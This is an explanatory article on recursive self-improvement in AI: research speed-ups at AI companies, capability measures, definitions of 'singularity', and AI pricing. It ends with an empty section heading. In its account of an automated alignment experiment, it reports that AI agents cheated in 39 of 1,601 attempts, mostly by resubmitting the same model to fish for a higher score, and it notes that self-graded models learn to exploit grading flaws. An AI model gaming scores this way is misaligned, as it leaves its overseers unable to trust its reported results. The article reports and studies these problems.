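# Is AI Making Itself Smarter? The Claim of Self-Improving AI and the Evidence for a Singularity

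## What is being claimed, and what a reader needs to know first

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The research and engineering that produces more capable models is called AI research and development (AI R&D). Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, use their own models for much of this work and report that doing so speeds up their research. Some people in the industry expect the process to accelerate until AI improves faster than anyone can follow, an outcome called an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity".

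*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, describes self-improvement as a process spread across AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure, so it need not consist of one program rewriting its own code. The process is recursive because improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A model that finds a bug in training code has taken part in AI R&D, but the improvement is recursive only if the fix makes the next model better at research.

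### Three propositions, and a separate one about competition

Much of the disagreement comes from people defending or attacking different claims under the same name. There are at least three, each stronger than the one before:

1. AI contributes to AI R&D.
2. That contribution makes AI progress faster.
3. The acceleration can sustain itself, without ever more money, chips and staff from outside.

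Almost everyone, including sceptics, accepts that AI contributes to AI development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

A company could hand most of its coding to AI and still progress no faster, if its researchers spend the hours they save waiting for experiments to finish, or if each new advance has become harder to find. The relevant measure is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI R&D goes with AI help than it would without. It depends heavily on whether it is measured for a task, a person or a company. A tenfold speed-up on one task might make a person twice as productive and the whole company only slightly faster. The best-known evidence at company scale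 is from November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

A speed-up also does not have to sustain itself. If AI help doubles the speed of a company's research and the benefit then stays at that level, progress continues at twice the old rate but does not accelerate further. In a feedback loop, each generation of better AI raises the rate at which AI improves. The loop is self-sustaining if it is strong enough to keep progress from slowing once outside inputs stop growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a "software-driven intelligence explosion", requiring progress to accelerate even with no growth in computing power or human researchers. According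 to that paper, some version of the loop already operates today, and there is no agreed measure of its strength.

The term RSI blurs these distinctions because writers define it differently. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even when humans still do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". A laboratory can therefore meet Ord's definition while still being some way short of Anthropic's.

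The claim that intelligence is not a perfect commodity is about competition. Buyers of a perfect commodity choose on price alone because every seller's product is interchangeable; wheat of a given grade comes close. If the intelligence that AI companies sell were like that, being a few months ahead would bring little lasting advantage. A lead could matter more if, as Ord argues, RSI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, though they add that the spread of capabilities to others could offset this.

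Neither claim implies the other. A strong loop could run at several companies at once while prices fall. A company could also keep a lead without a loop, for ordinary reasons such as better data or loyal customers.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents and code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but isn't yet very good at long tasks.

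Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, an automatic check or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. Chan and colleagues credit this method for recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can verify an answer quickly. They expect biology, for instance, to depend more on slower, more expensive feedback from the real world.

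Before and between the large runs, researchers test ideas at a smaller scale. Someone proposes a new mixture of training data or a change to the learning algorithm, trains small models with and without it, and estimates whether the gain will hold at full size. Sometimes it doesn't, and small experiments may reveal little about what works in frontier models. The computing power used for these trials is called experiment compute. Training compute is used to produce the model itself, and inference compute is used to run a finished model, including one that is doing research for its makers.

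Developers evaluate a model throughout training to find out what has gone wrong, and again before release to see what it can do and whether it is safe.

Human researchers divide their time among writing and debugging code, designing experiments, preparing data and training tasks, monitoring runs, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. AI has taken on more of the coding than of the other work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. AI has not fully taken over debugging either. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6, OpenAI's model of September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. Some of the time research takes also has little to do with human or AI labour.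 A frontier training run can take three months or more, and faster coding does not by itself shorten it.

### What the measurements measure

Showing that AI progress has accelerated requires a measure of capability. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once the best models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, its score no longer shows further improvement. Benchmarks also tend to consist of clearly specified tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of what a researcher does.

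The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gets round the first problem by combining more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is then

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they have tested, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never sat the same test.

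The formula depends only on the difference between C and D. The scale's zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a model with twice the ECI of another isn't "twice as capable" in any useful sense. Points gained per year can be compared across periods, but this assumes that a point means about the same thing at high scores as at low ones. A single score can also hide uneven progress, since a model may improve in mathematics without improving elsewhere.

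Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, but outsiders know less about how it differs. Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. If so, the two indexes could show different rates of improvement for the same models without either being wrong.

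METR's time horizon instead measures capability in human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate on that curve is 50%. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs.

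A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In December 2025 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The second figure is more informative for anyone who needs the work done reliably. METR's range of uncertainty extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data. Horizons have lengthened since 2023, when, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could manage only AI R&D tasks lasting seconds. They say the best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days. But tasks in a test suite come with instructions and a definition of success, and research programmes often have neither.

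ECI and the time horizon can show that the pace of progress has changed, but not why, because a score rises in the same way whether the improvement came from a larger training run, more staff or AI doing the research.

### The history of the idea, and what "singularity" means

The argument goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called this the "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He expected it to happen between 2005 and 2030, a forecast cited in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky framed the question in more economic terms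 by asking about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point after which people can no longer foresee events because minds greater than human ones are making the decisions, much as a chess novice can't foresee a grandmaster's moves. That point could come at almost any speed of growth.

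In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning. Ord uses it for a model in which capability heads towards infinity at a finite date. Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 24 months in total. If capability instead doubled every 12 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and remain finite at every later date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something would intervene first, and the model would be useful only up to that point. Shortening doubling times are the part of the model that carries over to the real world. When they occur without growing outside inputs, the dynamic is singularity-like, even if it later ends.

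Other writers use "singularity" to mean very fast growth. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines it as economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. Exponential growth is not necessarily fast. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone rich quickly.

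Axios defines "singularity" even more loosely, as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. By that definition, AI only has to be making AI progress faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". His remark is much easier to defend in this loose sense than in the mathematical one.

### Who holds which position in 2026

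The most confident statements come from inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic says its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he has a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more guarded. His piece with Favaro says RSI is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

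All these people have a commercial interest in being believed. Investors are funding work on self-improving AI, and Axios reports that one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside checks, particularly on results that only insiders can see. It doesn't show that the claims are false, and the companies' warnings about RSI also invite regulation they might prefer to avoid.

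Some of the alarm comes from people who don't sell AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's November findings, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself sees a somewhat less than 50% chance of AI that can fully automate AI R&D in 2027.

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues comes closest to a joint position. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki and Clark. They conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for one, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Semafor's *Research and development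 of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of the 25 experts questioned thought an intelligence explosion could follow once AI research was automated. However, a respondent who thought the chance was only one in ten might well have agreed.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, predicted in his two-part February 2026 essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement*, that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI took over the work. After METR's assessment, he distinguished between weak and strong recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron. In strong recursion, it plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. He sees ample evidence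 of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. However, his distinction is based on autonomy, which may not determine whether improvement continues. A loop with people in it might still sustain itself, and a fully automated laboratory might slow down as it ran into ever harder problems.

That last possibility is central to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) by Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who also argued against a near singularity in 2014. He agrees that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

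The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, have long argued that large language models, the kind of system the leading companies build, lack something that human-level intelligence requires. LeCun thinks the main thing missing is a model of how the physical world behaves. If they are right, automated researchers like today's might keep refining current methods without finding the different approach that further progress needs. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, include new AI paradigms among the software advances that automated research could deliver.

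## How using AI can produce better AI

A finished model doesn't learn from the work it does, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it. AI can improve AI only if its work goes into a later model or makes models cheaper to train and run. It can do this in four main ways: by doing research, producing the material that models learn from, making training and chips more efficient, or bringing in usage data and revenue after release.

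### Better outputs and better models

Several techniques look like self-improvement but leave the model unchanged. A chatbot can criticise its first draft and write a better one. A coding agent can run a program it has written, read the error message and fix the bug. In both cases, the next task starts with the same model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that names such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" cover methods with very different aims. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed outside standard. Far fewer study open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes the standard by which it judges itself.

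Agents are a harder case because they consist of a model and a harness, which is the instructions, tools, memory and code around the model. An agent can make lasting changes to its harness. Business Standard describes two examples. Darwin Gödel Machines, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, are coding agents that rewrite their own code and get better at doing so. Brain, from the AI search company Perplexity, keeps a record of what worked on earlier tasks, and in early results the correctness of its answers improved by 25% on familiar tasks. *recursive self improvement is three different things*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of gain an improvement "of systems, not of minds". A better harness could still make an agent a better AI researcher, but the underlying model improves only when the agent's work is used in a later round of training.

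### Writing code and running experiments

The most direct way to produce better AI with AI is to use it for research. A researcher describes an idea, and the model writes the code, runs a small-scale trial and adjusts the experiment. If the idea is used in the next big training run, the resulting model may be better at the same kind of research.

Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade to its computing infrastructure started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. It confirmed a fix in about two hours, and Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. A repair like this gets a planned model finished sooner but adds no new ideas to it.

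In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents did much more of the research themselves, studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters most here because a method has to work at that scale to improve the next frontier model.

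METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside evidence on how far this has gone inside a company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control of the process and used AI mostly as a research assistant. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

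### Producing data, training tasks and grades

Models can also produce training data for other models. In a simple version, an existing model attempts thousands of mathematics problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains a new model on the remaining solutions. If the new model can solve harder problems, the next round of data will contain harder examples.

According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which the previous model helps generate data to train the next one. His remark leaves open how much the generated data contributed.

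Reinforcement learning requires someone to build an environment, which consists of a task, a setting in which the model can attempt it and a way of grading the attempt. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites an account by Mechanize, a company that makes environments, in which one engineer spends a week correcting a single failure in a frontier model. Much of that work is programming, so AI could plausibly do a good deal of it. Another LessWrong post, *trust me bro just one more rl scale up*, predicts but does not measure "some (probably substantial) effect" from AIs helping to build environments.

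This channel most easily goes wrong in grading. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that training on self-generated data works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and works less well elsewhere. When a model grades its own work, training can teach it to exploit flaws in the grading instead of doing the work better. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, draws a similar lesson from AlphaZero, the company's game-playing system, which started with only the rules of chess and reached world-champion level within a day. Hassabis told Axios, in an interview that Business Standard cites, that in games, maths and coding "you can validate" whatever the system proposes. Most real-world situations provide no immediate, objective signal of success.

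### Making training and chips more efficient

An early case of AI speeding up its own training appears in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced a coding system of that name. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to search for better programs, and one of the programs it found made Gemini itself faster to train. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the procedure, which works like natural selection:

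1. A person provides a starting program and an evaluator, which gives any candidate program a score.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs found so far and changes them.
3. The evaluator scores the new versions.
4. The cycle begins again from the higher-scoring programs.

The program that helped Gemini was a kernel, a small piece of code that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. This suggests that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time, since

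0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01.

A 90-day training run would be about one day shorter. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. These savings are useful to a company of Google's size, but small beside the yearly gains in AI capability. The effect on staff time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments.

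AlphaEvolve has also helped design chips. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google integrated the change into an upcoming version of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. But a better chip design can't speed up training until Google has paid for the chips and had them manufactured.

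People put a lot of work into getting these results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Google DeepMind had reported setting up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. Both accounts can be true if the slow part is turning a vague problem into one that a program can score, since many mathematical problems are already in that form.

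Anthropic tests how well each new model can speed up AI training. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as it can while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

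Anthropic warns that Claude's 52-fold speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up in real-world training. Google's engineers, for example, had presumably removed most of the obvious waste from Gemini's training code before AlphaEvolve saved another 1%. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative because both had the same task. The later model's code ran about 17 times as fast as the earlier one's. The 4-fold human figure is a rougher guide, since a person with several weeks might do much better.

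### Usage data and revenue

Once a company deploys a model, users' sessions show where it fails, and the company can turn records of those sessions into tests or training material. Anthropic made a test from its own researchers' sessions with Claude. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

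Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so those percentages don't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. But the exercise turned ordinary use into a repeatable test of research judgement, which is otherwise hard to measure. AI research is an unusually favourable case because the developer is also the customer. In other fields, as Reed points out, AI companies have to persuade customers to share their data.

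Deployment also brings in revenue, which pays for the chips, staff and data used to improve the next model. The better model then earns more. This is a feedback loop of a sort, but any company with a popular product can reinvest its income.

If a company's chips, staff and budget stopped growing, AI could still find better training methods, produce better data and get more out of the existing chips. Those gains come from intelligence improving itself, even though the AI needs computing power to run. Gains from the extra chips that growing revenue would have bought would stop, because they come from money buying inputs. Usage data falls somewhere in between, since a better model attracts more use but the users supply much of the information.

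METR's assessment gives some evidence about which of these has mattered recently. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and that it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. That makes revenue an unlikely main explanation. Money still matters, because Anthropic has to pay for the computing power its researchers and their AI assistants depend on.

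### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research by retraining other models. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and the first author, Chen Yueh-Han, took part in its fellowship programme. The agents both ran the research and built the training data, so the experiment combines the first two channels.

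They worked on ten kinds of failure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets the model to do something harmful
- prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
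- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open-weight model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, to repair. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked that the code matched the description and followed the rules, which banned using test data or answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the target model, and a separate evaluator posted the score on a leaderboard that all five could read. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

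The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The evaluator combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. This falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, so an agent couldn't win by focusing on one and neglecting the others. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

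For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running the model behind an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

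This comparison favoured the agents, which could see their scores and try again, whereas the humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead probably came from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can generate many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

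The team then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so agents may need little help choosing a method once someone has defined the problem. But people had already decided which failures mattered, how to measure them and which shortcuts to forbid. The researchers still caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

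In a further test, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI 156), produced training data for a more capable one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI 158). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the scores don't show that the two versions were almost equally well aligned overall.

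The experiment comes close to one generation of AI building the next, but it aimed to improve behaviour and didn't test whether Sonnet 5 could make Opus 4.8 more capable, or better at research. It also depended on failures that quick tests could measure. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of agentic work, because each experiment would take much longer. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

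### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), the business school academics Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that today's AI "cannot make itself smarter". A model can't change its parameters while it runs, and making it smarter requires another training run with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but point out that people start every one of these loops.

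They are right about an individual model. But what they concede about training data is enough for improvement across generations, which doesn't require any model to alter itself. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark describes the fully automated form of this, with each version of Claude building the next. The "self" that improves is then a line of models. People may start each round, but that alone doesn't stop the rounds from speeding up.

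In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, because he worries that a closed system would run short of new ideas. Large groups of AI agents are usually copies of one model, so they tend to converge on the same approaches. He compares the result to the noise produced when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. He also argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics come from training on answers that can be checked automatically, and that these gains don't imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

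His main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to judge the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they had trouble deciding what evidence would settle a question, using feedback, and recognising when an approach had failed and they should start over. Because the study covered only two papers, it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do.

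The alignment experiment partly answers this. The agents did converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. On two of the ten failures, the agents switched to a different training method when it started to produce better results. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the agents produced more unusual ones. These scored as well or better on the benchmarks but had mixed results in the behavioural audits.

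Convergence is therefore less damaging when agents have a reliable score to improve. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer, and struggled to do so. Salvaggio's objection applies most strongly to a laboratory with no people. At present, human researchers supply new directions and abandon bad ones, so a loop that includes them can avoid some of the problem.

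### From better AI research to greater general ability

Even if AI becomes excellent at improving AI, it may not become better at everything else. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science, but Tom Reed argues that these skills won't produce superhuman ability across most fields until companies have deployed AI widely in the real world.

Reed thinks that models become good at the things they have a chance to practise, which is why their abilities are so uneven. Coding is a special case because the internet contains enormous amounts of actual code. There is no comparable public record of how people negotiate a deal or run a company, step by step. For most work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice, and a model trained on these is a bit like a chess player who has read a lot of commentary but never seen a game.

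Reed argues that learning more efficiently from data wouldn't solve this if the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulation wouldn't either, because automated researchers couldn't check whether their simulation matched the real task. Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a new product until they can buy it. An isolated laboratory could therefore keep raising its test scores without producing the same gains outside. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He notes that even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench.

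Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the non-profit Forethought, argues in Transformer that AI companies could keep improving AI systems that do AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. The companies build the models and also produce the data most relevant to AI research, mainly examples of people doing that research. This is a good defence of a loop within AI R&D, but it doesn't show that the resulting system would be good at medicine or business.

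AlphaEvolve's later work provides some evidence that it is useful more widely. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a problem in managing electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which another model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Neither field is AI research, so skill at improving algorithms does carry over to some extent. But solutions to both problems could be scored automatically, and Reed thinks most work lacks a way to do that.

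Another possible reply is that automated researchers could invent a system that learns quickly from experience. It could pick up new jobs soon after release, so it wouldn't need to master every job inside the laboratory. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a system without testing it on a varied set of real problems. His doubt is reasonable, but AI companies are less isolated than the laboratory in his argument. They already sell their models to customers in many industries, and a system that learned faster would need less of that experience to become good at a new task. Reed claims only that superintelligence would arrive through slow and expensive deployment, not that it is impossible. How slow deployment would be depends on how much real-world practice future systems will need.

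## Whether intelligence is a commodity

A company whose AI speeds up its research gains a lasting advantage only if its rivals can't get equally good AI. If intelligence is close to a commodity, so that rivals can buy or copy it within months, AI may still improve itself, but it will do so across the whole industry.

Wheat is close to a perfect commodity because millers don't care which farm grew it. A farmer who asks for more than the market price sells nothing, ten one-ton deliveries are as good as one ten-ton delivery, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of growing the wheat.

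Calling intelligence a commodity could mean any of three things:

- Models from different companies are interchangeable, so buyers choose on price.
- Many runs of a weaker model can replace one run of a stronger model.
- Skill at one task carries over to others, so the same intelligence is useful for any kind of work.

These can come apart. Two companies could sell equally good coding models that are both poor at biology, for example.

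### What falling prices show

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Newer models are more capable and often use more tokens, so a fair price comparison has to hold quality constant. Estimates that try to do this vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI has fallen 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Zhu (2026), found a fall of only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold.

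| Estimate | What it prices | Which models | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Completing tasks at a given level of performance | The cheapest route to that level | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | Those offering the best value | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token at a given level of capability | All those on sale with benchmark scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

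The two faster estimates follow the models that a well-informed buyer would choose. Zhu instead estimates how price varies with capability across the market, including models that offer poor value:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ,

where β is the extra price that sellers charge for more capability and δ takes a different value each month. The change in δ is the change in price at constant capability. Over Zhu's period, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their capability rose too, by an amount worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted change was therefore 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51. Since e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60, that is a fall of 40%.

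Including poor-value models explains only part of the difference. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a capability threshold, the price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. The rate of decline can also vary greatly with the level of performance chosen. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range. The estimates also cover different periods, and prices may have fallen unusually fast in the first years of the market.

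The decline has also been uneven. Two months in 2025 account for half of the total fall in Zhu's index. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026, although a moderate fall is within the margin of error. Zhu withdrew an earlier finding about the price per completed task because it was impossible to tell from the data whether that price had risen or fallen.

Even the fastest of these declines wouldn't prove that models are interchangeable, since a patented product can also get cheaper when its maker finds a better way to produce it. To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these, so they shouldn't sell for much more than they cost to run. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut costs about 3-fold a year. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models, whose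 parameters are private, than for open-weight ones, which suggests that competition also played some part. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens like other commodities, argues that companies with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers. If so, their prices could rise again.

Zhu's data on individual models are better evidence of whether models are interchangeable. In a perfect commodity market, a seller would have to cut an old model's price as soon as a better one went on sale at the same price. But in Zhu's data, the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu also cites research by Demirer and colleagues that found wide price differences among models of similar capability. However, few customers may be paying the old list prices, and large customers may negotiate discounts that don't appear in public data.

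### Open-weight models and the frontier

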